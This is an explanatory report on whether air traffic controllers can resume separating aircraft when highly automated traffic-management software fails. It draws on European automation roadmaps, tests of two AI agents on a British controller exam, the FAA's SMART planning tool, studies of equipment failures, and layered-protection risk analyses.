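# Whether air traffic controllers can resume control when highly automated traffic management fails

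## How controllers separate aircraft, and how much of it is automated

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving in an orderly way. Human controllers still do the core work of watching traffic on a radar display, deciding which aircraft should climb, descend or turn, and telling the pilots. Under Europe's long-term plan, software would make many of these decisions by 2045, at least in certain phases of flight, and controllers would supervise. The AI tool that the United States began using in 2026 only advises on routes and schedules, and controllers there remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

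Suppose software is separating every aircraft in a piece of airspace and it stops working. The aircraft keep flying, and an airliner in cruise covers about eight nautical miles a minute. Someone has to start giving instructions, beginning with the pair that will meet first. The question is whether a controller who has mostly been watching could do that, and for how many aircraft.

### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

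One controller or a small team handles each sector, or block of airspace, and must keep the aircraft in it a minimum distance apart. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minima that British trainees learn for en route traffic as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one airliner may pass 1,000 feet directly above another.

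In a hypothetical example of a controller's work, an eastbound airliner is at 33,000 feet and a northbound one is at 35,000 feet. Both fly at eight miles a minute, and their tracks cross at a right angle. The eastbound aircraft is 40 miles from the crossing point and the northbound one is 44 miles from it, so they are almost 60 miles apart. The eastbound aircraft must leave the sector at 37,000 feet, so it has to climb through the northbound aircraft's level.

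If neither aircraft turns, the horizontal distance between them drops below 5 miles after 4.9 minutes and reaches a minimum of 2.8 miles shortly afterwards. If they are also within 1,000 feet of each other vertically then, they will have lost separation. A predicted loss of separation is called a conflict, and the controller resolves it by issuing a clearance, which is an instruction or permission that the pilot follows.

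Several clearances would work. The controller can let the eastbound aircraft climb to 34,000 feet, hold it there until the tracks have crossed, and then clear it for the rest of the climb. Or the controller can turn the northbound aircraft to pass behind the other, which allows the full climb at once. A riskier option is to clear the eastbound aircraft straight to 37,000 feet and rely on it climbing out of the way in time. At 1,000 feet a minute, it passes 36,000 feet after three minutes, almost two minutes before the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other. At 500 feet a minute, it has reached only about 35,450 feet by then, and the two aircraft are too close.

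Trainees learn to avoid that risk. Carvell and colleagues describe a British course whose whole technique is based on ensured separation, which means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. The climb to 34,000 feet does this, while the straight climb works only as long as someone monitors it.

The last step is handing the aircraft to the next sector. Through a process called coordination, controllers in neighbouring sectors agree beforehand on the point and level at which it will cross the boundary. If the eastbound aircraft cannot reach 37,000 feet by then, its controller has to renegotiate the level with a colleague who may already have planned other traffic around it. A real sector contains many such pairs of aircraft at once, each at a different stage, and the controller is also talking to pilots throughout.

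### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

If software is controlling the same two aircraft instead, it chooses the straight climb because it can check the climb rate every few seconds and correct the plan if the aircraft is slow. One minute later, the software stops working while the eastbound aircraft is passing 33,500 feet and climbing at only 500 feet a minute.

The supervising controller has just under four minutes before the two aircraft lose separation. During the first minute, the controller can easily prevent this by telling the pilot of the climbing aircraft to level off at 34,000 feet. Once the aircraft has climbed past that level, the controller will probably have to turn one of the two, and a turn takes time to open up a gap and has to fit around nearby traffic.

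Using that first minute well depends on situation awareness. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave the term its standard definition in 1995, with three levels that build on one another:

- Perception is taking in the elements of the situation: here, the two aircraft, their levels and headings, and the fact that one of them is climbing.
- Comprehension is understanding what those elements mean together. The climb is slow, and the crossing point is close.
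- Projection is foreseeing what happens next, which in this case is that the aircraft will be less than 5 miles and about 450 feet apart in four minutes.

A radar display supplies material for perception. The other two levels exist only in the controller's head, and building them takes time and attention.

A controller who personally gave the climb clearance would already have most of this, because anyone who chooses a risky clearance knows why it is risky and what to watch for. A supervisor who saw the software issue it among dozens of others may know neither. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem: people who supervise automation lose awareness of the situation, or readiness to act in it, because the automation is doing the work.

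Awareness and readiness can fail separately. A supervisor who understands the current traffic may still be slow to issue clearances after months without giving any. More frequent manual practice would help with that, but it would do little for a well-practiced supervisor who knows nothing about the current aircraft after looking away for ten minutes.

### The European automation levels

The *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) sets out how much decision-making software is meant to take over from people in Europe, and when. It comes from SESAR JU, the European Union's partnership for modernising air traffic management (ATM). Its case for automation starts with traffic growth. Europe handled nearly 11 million flights in 2019, and the plan forecasts about 16 million a year by 2050, along with drones, air taxis and high-altitude aircraft in the same airspace. According to the plan, new systems are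 not arriving fast enough to keep up.

An appendix, SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, describes the levels of automation and names the human role at levels 1 to 4.

| Level | Human role | Who does what | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Software lays out the feasible options, and the person makes every decision | None given |
| 2 | Director | Software works out the best solution; the person evaluates it, improves it where necessary and has the final say | 2035 |
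| 3 | Supervisor | The person chooses which aircraft or tasks the software handles, and can override it | None given |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Software acts by itself within a predefined scope, and the person supervises | 2045, for certain phases of flight |

The roadmap puts European air traffic management still at level 0 in 2030, with machine learning gradually coming in to support planning and control. The whole system is supposed to be at level 2 in 2035, and parts of it at level 4 in 2045.

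Level 3 has no date of its own, but it matters for takeover because a level 4 system suggests going back to level 3 or lower when it detects that it risks leaving the conditions it was designed for. At level 3, a person decides which aircraft to leave to the software and which to handle personally. The safeguarder's first job on getting the traffic back may therefore be to sort it, which requires understanding everything in the sector and projecting how it will develop.

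The arrangement also relies on the software detecting in time that it is near its limits, and a program that has crashed cannot suggest anything. Within the same few pages, the roadmap sets a different aim, in which automation handles both normal and abnormal situations in the phases of flight that it fully controls. The roadmap does not specify which approach should handle a sudden failure.

Two other changes in the roadmap would affect what a safeguarder knows. Controllers today know particular sectors well. Under the roadmap they could serve wider areas, and their competence would be in operating the system rather than in specific sectors. Voice would also no longer be the main means of communication. Slides by Nunez for a 2026 session at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, describe software that would issue routine clearances and send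 them to the aircraft automatically by data link. A supervisor who neither spoke the clearances nor heard pilots read them back would lose a steady source of information about what each aircraft is doing. SESAR JU does promise training to help controllers gain and keep the appropriate skills, and wants controllers involved in the design from an early stage.

The roadmap links its levels to a second scale, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which applies only to systems that use AI and has six steps in three pairs. At 1A the AI adds to what a person perceives or understands, and at 1B it helps the person decide. At 2A the AI cooperates with the person by carrying out tasks towards the person's goal, and at 2B they collaborate on a shared goal and can work through a problem together. At 3A the AI decides and acts but a person can override it, and at 3B nobody can.

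The two scales measure slightly different things, so matching their levels by definition is approximate. The enhanced decision-maker corresponds to EASA's level 1, since the person decides everything, and the safeguarder is closest to 3A. The middle levels match less closely, because EASA's scale describes how the person and machine work together, while SESAR JU's describes who picks the solution and who picks the aircraft. The line between 3A and 3B matters most for takeover, because an override is useful only to someone who knows what to do instead.

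### Where things stood in late 2026

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that no system in operation anywhere automates the controller's decisions. They said existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but the controller works out what to do. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* also describes current aids as limited to detecting conflicts. It presents ARGOS, which is in development at the organisation's Maastricht centre, as a system that could propose solutions and, under certain conditions, carry them out. The most prominent deployment of AI in air traffic since January 2026, an American planning tool called SMART, does not choose clearances for controllers either.

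#### Two software agents on a trainee course

Carvell and colleagues put two programs through the practical examination for new trainees at the college run by NATS, the main British provider of air traffic services. The test, which indicates how close software is to doing a controller's job, was part of Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

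The human version is a five-month course in which students work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector, Medway, and are then tested on exercises they have not seen before. The researchers rebuilt these exercises in their own simulator. Each program controlled traffic in three half-hour examination runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then graded each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Passing requires a satisfactory grade in every competency.

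One program, Hawk, follows rules that its makers drew from interviews with controllers and from training materials. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to search for a set of flight paths through the sector that is safe and efficient.

| Program and date of test | Passed in | Failed in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
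| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved between the two rounds because of fairly specific changes. In January, it failed three times across two exercises to get aircraft to their agreed exit levels, and one failure was serious enough to involve two other sectors. The developers changed its logic to prioritize exit levels, and in August every aircraft left at the right one. They also made it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, after the first report criticized its short-term plans for neglecting the overall traffic situation.

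Both programs failed on safety, although neither let two aircraft get closer than the minimum, according to the assessor's comments. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe clearance and failed six times to ensure separation, and that Falcon did not ensure safety in several situations. As with the straight climb, the aircraft stayed apart for part of the time only because nothing unexpected happened. A researcher who counted only losses of separation would have missed these faults.

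The grading seems reasonably sound. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by software. Their agreement was fairly good (Kendall's W was 0.64, where 1 is perfect), and they were at least as consistent when grading the software as when grading the trainees.

The test was also easier than the job in some ways. The examiners left out communication and human factors, two of the course's six competencies, and the programs sent instructions through the simulator's software interface instead of by voice. The basic course is only the first stage of a controller's training.

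These grades, however, are better evidence of what was hard for software in 2025 than of its limits. The last of them is from August 2025, and neither program uses the large learned models behind most of the recent progress in AI. One of the early failures may have had little to do with controlling aircraft. An article that CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, published in 2025 said that one agent's design was sound but that it performed poorly because limited processing power made its code too slow to keep up in real time. Aerospace America reported that the partners next planned a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time data on actual traffic.

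#### What SMART does and does not do

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began using it on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centers, which control traffic between airports. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026), SMART uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity.

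FAA specialists in Washington review its output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to the relevant facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. According to some press accounts, controllers make that decision. For instance, Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers can heed or ignore the recommendations. Either way, a person decides whether to follow the recommendation, which concerns a route or a schedule.

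The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page description, calls the tool a "planning layer" alongside existing systems and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. It also says SMART identifies "potential conflicts", but these are mostly clashes between plans before departure, such as too many flights heading for the same airspace at the same hour. Controllers use "conflict" to mean that two particular aircraft are about to get too close.

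Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blurred the difference in April 2026. In remarks that The Air Current quoted, he said the software would let a controller adjust a flight path an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, compared with the 15 minutes' warning controllers get now. Small early changes could well reduce the number of close encounters, but they cannot replace separation. At eight miles a minute, a one-minute error in predicting when an aircraft will reach a point means it is about eight miles from where it was expected, which is more than the 5-mile minimum. Winds and late departures easily produce errors of that size over two hours, so somebody still has to check the two aircraft again when they are ten minutes apart.

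The results so far are modest. Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports FAA figures showing that 180 flights had been rerouted since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days between launch and announcement. The company Air Space Intelligence won the 12-year, $875 million contract behind the tool in June 2026. According to the FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence to Deploy State-of-the-Art Air Traffic Control Software* (2026), the contract also covers a new data system for the command center, of which SMART is one part.

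More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards the tool would have to meet before it was extended nationally. The FAA announced the national extension on day 50, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

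Those are fair questions about a planning tool, but they have little to do with whether controllers can take over when automation fails. If SMART failed on a busy afternoon, planners would lose a forecast and delays would probably grow. The controllers in each sector would still know their traffic because they would already have been separating it themselves.

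## The view that controllers can be the fallback

When radars, radios or flight-plan computers fail, controllers already keep aircraft apart while engineers look for the fault. On one view, highly automated traffic management would be no different, and if the software separating the aircraft stopped, the controller supervising it would take over.

European planners rely on this view when they have a level 4 system hand work back to controllers at the limit of its operational scope, the range of traffic and conditions it is designed to handle alone. SESAR JU's *3.3 Key transformation levers*, a chapter of their master plan, promises a system in which people can "act flexibly especially in non-nominal situations".

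American officials use similar language about a less ambitious modernization programme, which includes SMART and leaves separation with controllers. "We do not replace humans in how we manage the airspace," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in April 2026, according to CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, was blunter. "Humans will separate airplanes," he said, as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

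### The case for keeping a person in reserve

Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report for EUROCONTROL, start their case for human involvement from the premise that every machine fails eventually and its backup can fail with it. Two copies of a system may share a power supply or follow the same mistaken specification. A program that monitors the automation can also be wrong, so it needs monitoring too. In July 2000, the main and backup power for Sydney's air traffic control system both failed during a busy evening. Pilots talked to one another directly and flew prearranged holding patterns until the computers came back.

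People can also handle situations that no designer foresaw, because they can return to the basic aim of keeping aircraft apart, one pair at a time. This advantage has shrunk since 2004, because general-purpose AI models now work through problems that nobody wrote rules for, so software may also be able to handle unforeseen situations. The argument about shared faults has held up better, since two copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, while a controller has different weaknesses from the software.

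Most failures are also partial. A controller who lost the software that chooses clearances would probably still have a radar picture and a working radio. At the centres that Shorrock and Straeter visited, a duplicate system usually took over before controllers noticed anything, and the failures they did notice were often minor, such as a broken mouse. But a partial failure can be harder to spot than a total one. Controllers notice when a printer stops producing flight strips, the slips that summarise each flight, but an electronic strip can keep showing believable but wrong data. Shorrock and Straeter expected subtle faults like this to make up a growing share of failures.

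Another argument is legal. Controllers hold personal licences, which in the European Union carry endorsements for particular sectors or working positions. A regulator can test the holder, require retraining or withdraw the licence, and after an accident a person can answer for the decision. Defenders of the human fallback conclude that whoever bears the responsibility must be able to step in.

The controllers who ought to be able to take over may still be unable to, because being responsible for 20 aircraft does not mean knowing where they are going. The rules are also likely to change. SESAR JU expects controller licensing to evolve with the planned move away from sector-specific competence, and it describes people and automation as sharing responsibility for safety. A regulator who still wanted a human fallback would then have to start examining whether licence holders can take over unfamiliar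 traffic from software that has just failed.

### What happened when equipment failed

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Seattle en route centre, where controllers lost nearly all their systems at once on 15 January 1999. A routine test interrupted the power for less than a second. The computers had to restart, the main communication system failed, and the radar displays took 45 to 75 minutes to return. Shorrock and Straeter report that controllers restored a limited service within a few minutes, using an emergency radio and paper strips.

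They also interviewed 31 staff at four European centres about their experience, though in their abstract they report 30 staff at three centres. They set aside the interview with one military controller. Nine of the 31 were controllers and 14 worked on the engineering side. The controllers said that no system failure had led to a loss of separation.

That record is good, but it is based on few serious failures, and some of those came at convenient times. One centre lost all its radar for 100 seconds in the early morning, and another lost sixty communication lines for six to eight hours while traffic was light. Some controllers stressed that failures were much worse in heavy or complex traffic.

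Recovery also means handling less traffic. When the flight-data system fails at one of the centres, managers stop new aircraft from entering its airspace and call all staff back to the control room. If the system is still down after six minutes, they declare manual operations. One controller may then give the instructions in a sector while a colleague writes the strips and coordinates with the neighbours. Managers let traffic back in gradually but may have to cut it again when the system returns, because moving from handwritten to electronic strips is a lot of work. Full recovery sometimes has to wait until late at night.

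Shorrock and Straeter used the interviews and earlier research to build the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT), which helps a group of staff think through a failure before it happens. Suppose two labels swap places on the radar display, so that each aircraft appears under the other's callsign. The group would work through six steps:

1. Context covers the conditions that affect everything else, such as traffic, training, procedures and staffing.
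2. Cause is whatever led to the failure, in this case perhaps an error in the database that matches radar codes to callsigns.
3. Problem covers both the technical fault and what it does to the controller's work. Here, the controller can no longer trust the labels.
4. Effects and exposure are how badly the service suffers, for how long, and how many aircraft are involved. A swap affects two aircraft, but it may last until someone notices.
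5. Recovery begins with detection, which may happen only when the wrong aircraft obeys an instruction. The controller then works out which labels are wrong, perhaps by asking a pilot to send an identifying signal, and corrects them. Engineers look for the underlying fault and repair it.
6. Outcome is a period of checking whether the fix worked and whether it caused new trouble. If it did not work, staff try again, provided that they still have time.

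Recovery depends in large part on the procedures and training in place before a failure. Only two of the centres had written procedures for system failures, and one of them gave each role a separate short guide for every failure it had identified. One centre told its newer controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible, and so did not train them for it. At two centres, older controllers had learned procedural control, which uses reported positions and times to separate aircraft without radar, but newer ones had not. Staff at another centre worried that more reliable equipment left them with fewer chances to practise recovering.

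RAFT organises these questions but does not show how well controllers would perform. Its developers proposed it as a way to predict recovery and recommended further work to test it.

### How small troubles combine

In *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems* (2018), Edwards and Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center studied how problems build up in a control room. Graceful degradation means losing performance in steps that keep traffic safe, instead of all at once. They interviewed 12 retired controllers from California with an average of 27 years' experience. In one interview, the controllers recalled problems from their careers. In the other, they imagined a sector with 20 aircraft and talked through a data-link failure, a thunderstorm blocking several routes, and both together.

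The technical causes they described included failed radars, radios and phone lines, missing flight data, and conflict alerts that sounded so often that controllers ignored them. Environmental causes included thunderstorms, turbulence, aircraft emergencies and pilots' requests. Human causes included fatigue, stress, poor teamwork, and having too much or too little to do.

Controllers treated a single problem as part of the job. Harm came more often from several small problems at once, and one controller described their combined effect as exponential. In a thunderstorm, for example, pilots ask to fly around the weather, and the controller has to watch how far each one goes before returning to the route. If the controller is also tired, they plan more slowly and can more easily miss an aircraft on the other side of the screen.

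Edwards and Lee use the term functional failure for a tool that works as designed but doesn't help in the circumstances. The retired controllers thought data link would be inadequate during a thunderstorm and that they would have to go back to voice. They would then lose the tool's help just as the weather was adding to their work, and no alarm would sound. One controller said that having to do this at peak traffic "would push me over the edge".

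The controllers mentioned some ways to limit harm before trouble starts: backup equipment, refresher training before the rainy season, morning briefings on expected weather, and spare room between sectors. Once trouble had started, their strategies mostly aimed to gain time or space. In tight airspace they preferred to put aircraft at different levels, because that needs little monitoring. If they could not, they turned aircraft, and after that they adjusted speeds and the spacing between aircraft in a line. They could also borrow airspace from a neighbouring sector and, as a last resort, have departures held on the ground. One controller said the urgent tasks after a technical failure are to check that all aircraft are separated and then get them out of the sector as quickly as possible.

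Edwards and Lee collected recollections and imagined responses from a dozen volunteers and did not measure anyone's performance. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how experienced controllers contain problems than of how often they succeed.

### From working the traffic to supervising it

In all of these cases, the controllers had been separating aircraft themselves until something broke. The controllers in Seattle had given the clearances, so they would still have known their traffic when the displays went dark. The traffic was also at a level that people were already handling. A controller supervising an automated system might not know the traffic as well, and there might be more of it than people are used to handling themselves.

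Even controllers who have been handling the traffic can lose track of it when their equipment fails. Shorrock and Straeter describe a 2001 simulation by Low and Donohoe in which controllers on two London sectors lost either all radar or the callsigns and heights on their displays. Their awareness declined as the failure went on, mainly because they became less accurate about where aircraft were. When the callsigns and heights disappeared, their attention narrowed to the area around Heathrow and Gatwick.

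If only the separation software failed, a supervisor would be better off in one respect, because the radar would still show where every aircraft was. It would not show why the software had put them there or what it would have done next. An earlier review, *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations* (Edwards and Lee, 2017), argues that a controller who is out of the loop needs time to build a picture, find the problem and form a plan, and so acts later than one who is already engaged. It also questions whether anyone could manually control a number of aircraft that had been manageable only with automation. One of the retired controllers raised the same worry.

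Shorrock and Straeter are sceptical too, even though they argue for keeping people involved. They write that if designers automate a task because people do it badly, it seems untenable to expect people to do it well after the automation fails. Some laboratory studies in their review found that people recovered more slowly when automation had been making the decisions.

The retired controllers found trouble easiest to handle when they expected it and it built up gradually, as a forecast storm does, and hardest when it was sudden and unexpected. A level 4 system that detected early that it was nearing the limits of its scope could give a supervisor similar warning, but a crash would be sudden. The operational record therefore supports an orderly handover more strongly than a rescue after a sudden failure. Even in an orderly handover, a supervisor who had only been watching would need enough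 warning to understand the whole sector.

### Training, equipment and time

Defenders can accept these differences and reply that supervisors can be prepared for a failure. Shorrock and Straeter recommend regular practice in recovery, and they describe a kind of procedure that the nuclear industry developed for operators who cannot tell which fault they have. It starts from a symptom, such as an aircraft that is not following its instructions, and guides the operator to the correct action. That would suit a supervisor who has no time to investigate why the software stopped. Trainers would also have to teach the strategies for gaining time and space that the retired controllers learned on the job rather than in formal training.

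Better equipment would also help. Shorrock and Straeter want voice radio to remain available after data link arrives, so that controllers can warn and instruct pilots immediately. They also want displays to show how far controllers can trust the information on them. SESAR JU plans to watch for early signs that a system is deteriorating, which could give controllers warning of some failures that would otherwise be sudden.

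Giving controllers time to take over is harder, because aircraft already in the sector keep flying even if managers stop new arrivals. Designers could limit the software to clearances that keep aircraft separated, and planners could keep traffic below the software's maximum. Edwards and Lee argue for a traffic level that leaves controllers a buffer. Leaving this buffer would give up some of the extra capacity that Europe wants from automation.

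The reply also depends on having enough people. The controllers in these interviews rarely recovered alone. Colleagues wrote strips, supervisors dealt with the engineers, and neighbouring sectors took aircraft. Shorrock and Straeter ask where the extra staff would come from if a centre had set its staffing on the assumption that the automation was working. SESAR JU's plan for controllers to cover wider areas makes that question more pressing because it could leave fewer people on hand for the same traffic.

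## The view that automation must cope with its own failures

Keeping traffic low enough for a controller to take over would defeat much of the purpose of automation. Dwyer and Landry wrote in 2009 that automation was apparently the only way to expand the capacity of controlled airspace as much as planners wanted. If it succeeds, a busy sector will hold more aircraft than a controller can separate, so a controller cannot be an adequate backup. On this view, a second automated system has to keep the aircraft apart when the first one fails.

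*Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) describes a NASA simulation that took 13 to 17 aircraft as the normal load of a high-altitude American sector. Traffic ran at about twice that density, with peaks of well over 30. A controller who could separate at most 17 aircraft alone would have 13 too many if they had to take back 30. Practice would have to nearly double that controller's capacity for them to handle all 30.

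The argument applies only where automation is used to handle more traffic. If the same software were used to lighten controllers' work at today's traffic levels, the number of aircraft would not by itself prevent them from taking over. But planners have good reason to want the extra traffic. In Windhorst and Erzberger's simulation of the Cleveland en route centre, delays grew significantly more slowly with rising demand when software found and resolved the conflicts.

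American planners accepted the argument early. Congress set up the Joint Planning and Development Office to design NextGen, the country's long-term modernisation of air traffic. Cabrall and colleagues summarise the office's plan as combining reliance on automation with "modes that do not require full reliance on humans as backup". The word "full" allows people to be part of the backup. However, *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations* (2008) describes safety and graceful degradation as open research issues for most of the future operations in both NextGen and its European counterpart, SESAR.

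### The Automated Airspace Concept

Heinz Erzberger of NASA's Ames Research Center proposed the Automated Airspace Concept in 2001 and developed it with his colleague Russell Paielli in 2002. Later papers call it the Advanced Airspace Concept. Thipphavong's *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept* describes its four layers of protection in the order they act.

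The first is the Autoresolver, a ground-based program that handles nearly all conflicts. It receives positions from radar and from the aircraft's satellite navigation, predicts each flight's path from its flight plan, and compares the paths in pairs. When it finds a conflict 3 to 20 minutes ahead, it looks for a new path that stays clear of other traffic for at least 20 minutes, and sends it to the aircraft by data link. In fast-time simulations, which run without people, it handled up to three times the traffic of the day.

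TSAFE, the Tactical Separation-Assured Flight Environment, covers the last three minutes before a loss of separation. It also runs on the ground, in parallel with the Autoresolver, but is simpler and puts safety ahead of efficiency. It projects each aircraft forward on its present course instead of using the flight plan. If it finds a conflict, it sends a new heading or altitude, and a synthesised voice reads the instruction to the pilots.

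The two remaining layers already exist. TCAS, airliners' onboard collision avoidance system, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to measure how far away they are, and tells the pilots to climb or descend. If that fails too, the pilots may see the other aircraft and avoid it.

Suppose the Autoresolver had cleared the slow climb in the earlier example and then crashed. TSAFE could act from three minutes before the loss of separation, when the climbing aircraft would be just short of 34,000 feet. It would have to stop the climb at once or turn one of the two aircraft. If TSAFE had crashed as well, TCAS would act with about a minute left. None of these steps requires a controller to understand the situation.

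### What still goes to the controller

Controllers in this design still handle emergencies and special requests from pilots. In the version that Cabrall and colleagues tested, the software also passed a conflict to the controller if its solution required more than roughly 90 seconds of delay, a 60-degree turn, a 2,200-foot altitude change or a 50-knot speed change.

The controller also handles some equipment failures. An aircraft that loses its data link can no longer receive automatic clearances, so the controller has to give them by voice. This is usually manageable, because separating two aircraft may require moving only one, and the software can move the one whose link still works.

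Losing a transponder, the onboard radio that answers radar with the aircraft's identity and altitude, is worse. If the software can no longer locate an aircraft, neither the Autoresolver nor TSAFE can keep it apart from other aircraft. Thipphavong points out that a controller might still see a bare radar echo and work from that.

In all these cases the controller takes back one or two aircraft, which is far more realistic than taking back 30. But the traffic around them may still be at twice today's density. To steer an aircraft with no transponder through that traffic, the controller has to know where the neighbouring aircraft are going and perhaps move some of them too. The prototype's display offered limited help at first glance because it showed a routine aircraft only as a small symbol with its altitude. It expanded the label when a problem needed attention or the controller asked.

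Cabrall and colleagues tried this arrangement in August 2012 with five current FAA managers, all certified radar controllers, working five simulated Cleveland sectors. After a day of training, they worked six 40-minute runs. The researchers judged the division of work successful at up to twice today's traffic density. Some participants left the software to run, while others intervened often. Controllers could also block it from sending solutions to aircraft they wanted to handle themselves. Two people supervising the same automation could therefore be in very different positions if it failed.

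### The calculated risk of collision

NASA researchers and their colleagues have tried to calculate whether the layers would be safe enough. John Andrews, Erzberger and Jerry Welch published the first analysis in 2006. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to an accident and lets an analyst combine their probabilities. The analysis covered normal operation, service interruptions, and aircraft that depart from their clearances because of a fault in information or control. According to Thipphavong, the results suggested that the concept could reach the safety level expected in 20 to 30 years' time if it had suitable safety features.

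David Blum, Thipphavong and colleagues followed in 2010 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws failures at random over a very large number of trials. Each trial follows two aircraft that would have a near mid-air collision if nothing intervened. The estimated risk met their target for automated separation. Thipphavong then ran ten billion trials of the same model and compared the results with those of a faster method. Because the faster method splits the problem into smaller simulations, it shows which failures produce the risk. The table gives the faster method's results. In every row, TCAS and the pilots' lookout have failed too.

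| What goes wrong on the ground | Near collisions per billion encounters | Collisions per billion encounters |
|---|---|---|
| The software cannot locate at least one aircraft | 27 | 9.0 |
| Neither program detects the conflict | 1.7 | 0.60 |
| Only TSAFE detects it, and no solution gets through | 0.0085 | 0.0033 |
| Only the Autoresolver detects it, and no solution gets through | 0.0066 | 0.0025 |
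| Both detect it, and no solution gets through | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 29 | 9.7 |

Adjusted for how often such encounters would occur, this comes to one collision every 246 years on average. The slower method gave one every 281 years. These figures are based on only 103 and 89 simulated collisions, so chance alone could explain the difference.

More than 90% of the risk comes from aircraft that the software cannot locate. Cases in which both programs detect a conflict but cannot solve it contribute almost nothing, partly because the model gave the modules that work out solutions a one-in-a-million chance of failing. For TSAFE's module, this figure was an assumption. The parts of TCAS other than the transponder and the cockpit speaker had a one-in-ten chance of failing on each aircraft. When TCAS was not working, the pilots failed to avoid the other aircraft 30% of the time.

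Thipphavong varied some of the inputs to see which ones mattered:

- With transponders ten times as likely to fail, the average time between collisions fell to 157 years. With failures a hundred times as likely, it fell to 10 years.
- When both programs were 20% more likely to miss a conflict, it fell to 101 years.
- When pilots failed to avoid the other aircraft half the time instead of 30%, it fell to 141 years.

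Changing the failure rate of the cockpit speakers made little difference. *Safety and sensitivity analysis of the advanced airspace concept for nextgen* (Shortle, Sherry and colleagues, 2012) used a different kind of model and also found the transponder's failure rate to be critical.

These figures are encouraging for isolated faults, but they give little information about a failure of the whole system. Thipphavong treated component failures as independent and considered one pair of aircraft at a time. Both assumptions would fail if a ground computer stopped separating all the aircraft in a sector at once. Thipphavong also assumed that any solution that reached the aircraft would work in all traffic situations, but in a crowded sector, turning an aircraft away from one conflict can create another.

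Thipphavong also counted a failure only if it occurred within eight minutes of the near collision. Monitoring equipment was assumed to detect any earlier failure, and something was assumed to be done about it. If that means a controller taking over the traffic, Thipphavong assumed that the takeover would succeed.

### When several layers fail together

Critics of layered protection object that the layers may share a cause of failure. Suppose three layers each fail once in 100 encounters. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million encounters. But if all three depend on one component that fails once in 10,000 encounters, they fail together at least that often, about a hundred times as often as if they were independent, and improving the individual layers barely reduces the risk.

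In a report for NASA, *A Conceptual and Computational Framework for Identifying and Predicting the Performance*, Volovoi (2011) traced these connections through the Automated Airspace Concept. The Autoresolver, TSAFE and TCAS all use the transponder. The two ground programs, the Autoresolver and TSAFE, also share the equipment that locates aircraft, and TSAFE and TCAS share the cockpit speaker. Volovoi warns that an analyst who ignores such links can underestimate the risk.

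Repeated attempts have a similar weakness. The software can try about 15 times to resolve a conflict, at half-minute intervals. If the software misses the conflict on the first attempt because the predicted paths are uncertain, it may detect it on the second, when the aircraft are closer and the prediction is better. But a broken transponder stays broken for all the remaining attempts. Volovoi calculated how permanent faults build up from one attempt to the next, because multiplying the failure rates would give a meaningless answer.

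The designers respond by making the layers different from one another. TSAFE has a simpler task than the Autoresolver and predicts paths differently, so one programming mistake is less likely to disable both. TCAS runs on the aircraft, separately from the ground computers. Volovoi agrees that diversity gives some protection against shared causes of failure. But the report also describes a vicious cycle in which engineers add backups to deal with the faults of a complex system, and the backups make it more complex.

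How well the reply works depends on the shared cause. It is strongest for software faults, although two programs can still follow the same mistaken specification. It is weaker for bad data, because TSAFE uses the same data as the Autoresolver. TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft itself but relies on that aircraft to report its altitude, so a wrong altitude could mislead all three systems. A power outage like the one in Sydney in 2000 could stop both ground programs at once unless they had independent supplies. TCAS would keep working, but it only prevents collisions at the last moment, so the controller would have to take over planning traffic for the whole sector.

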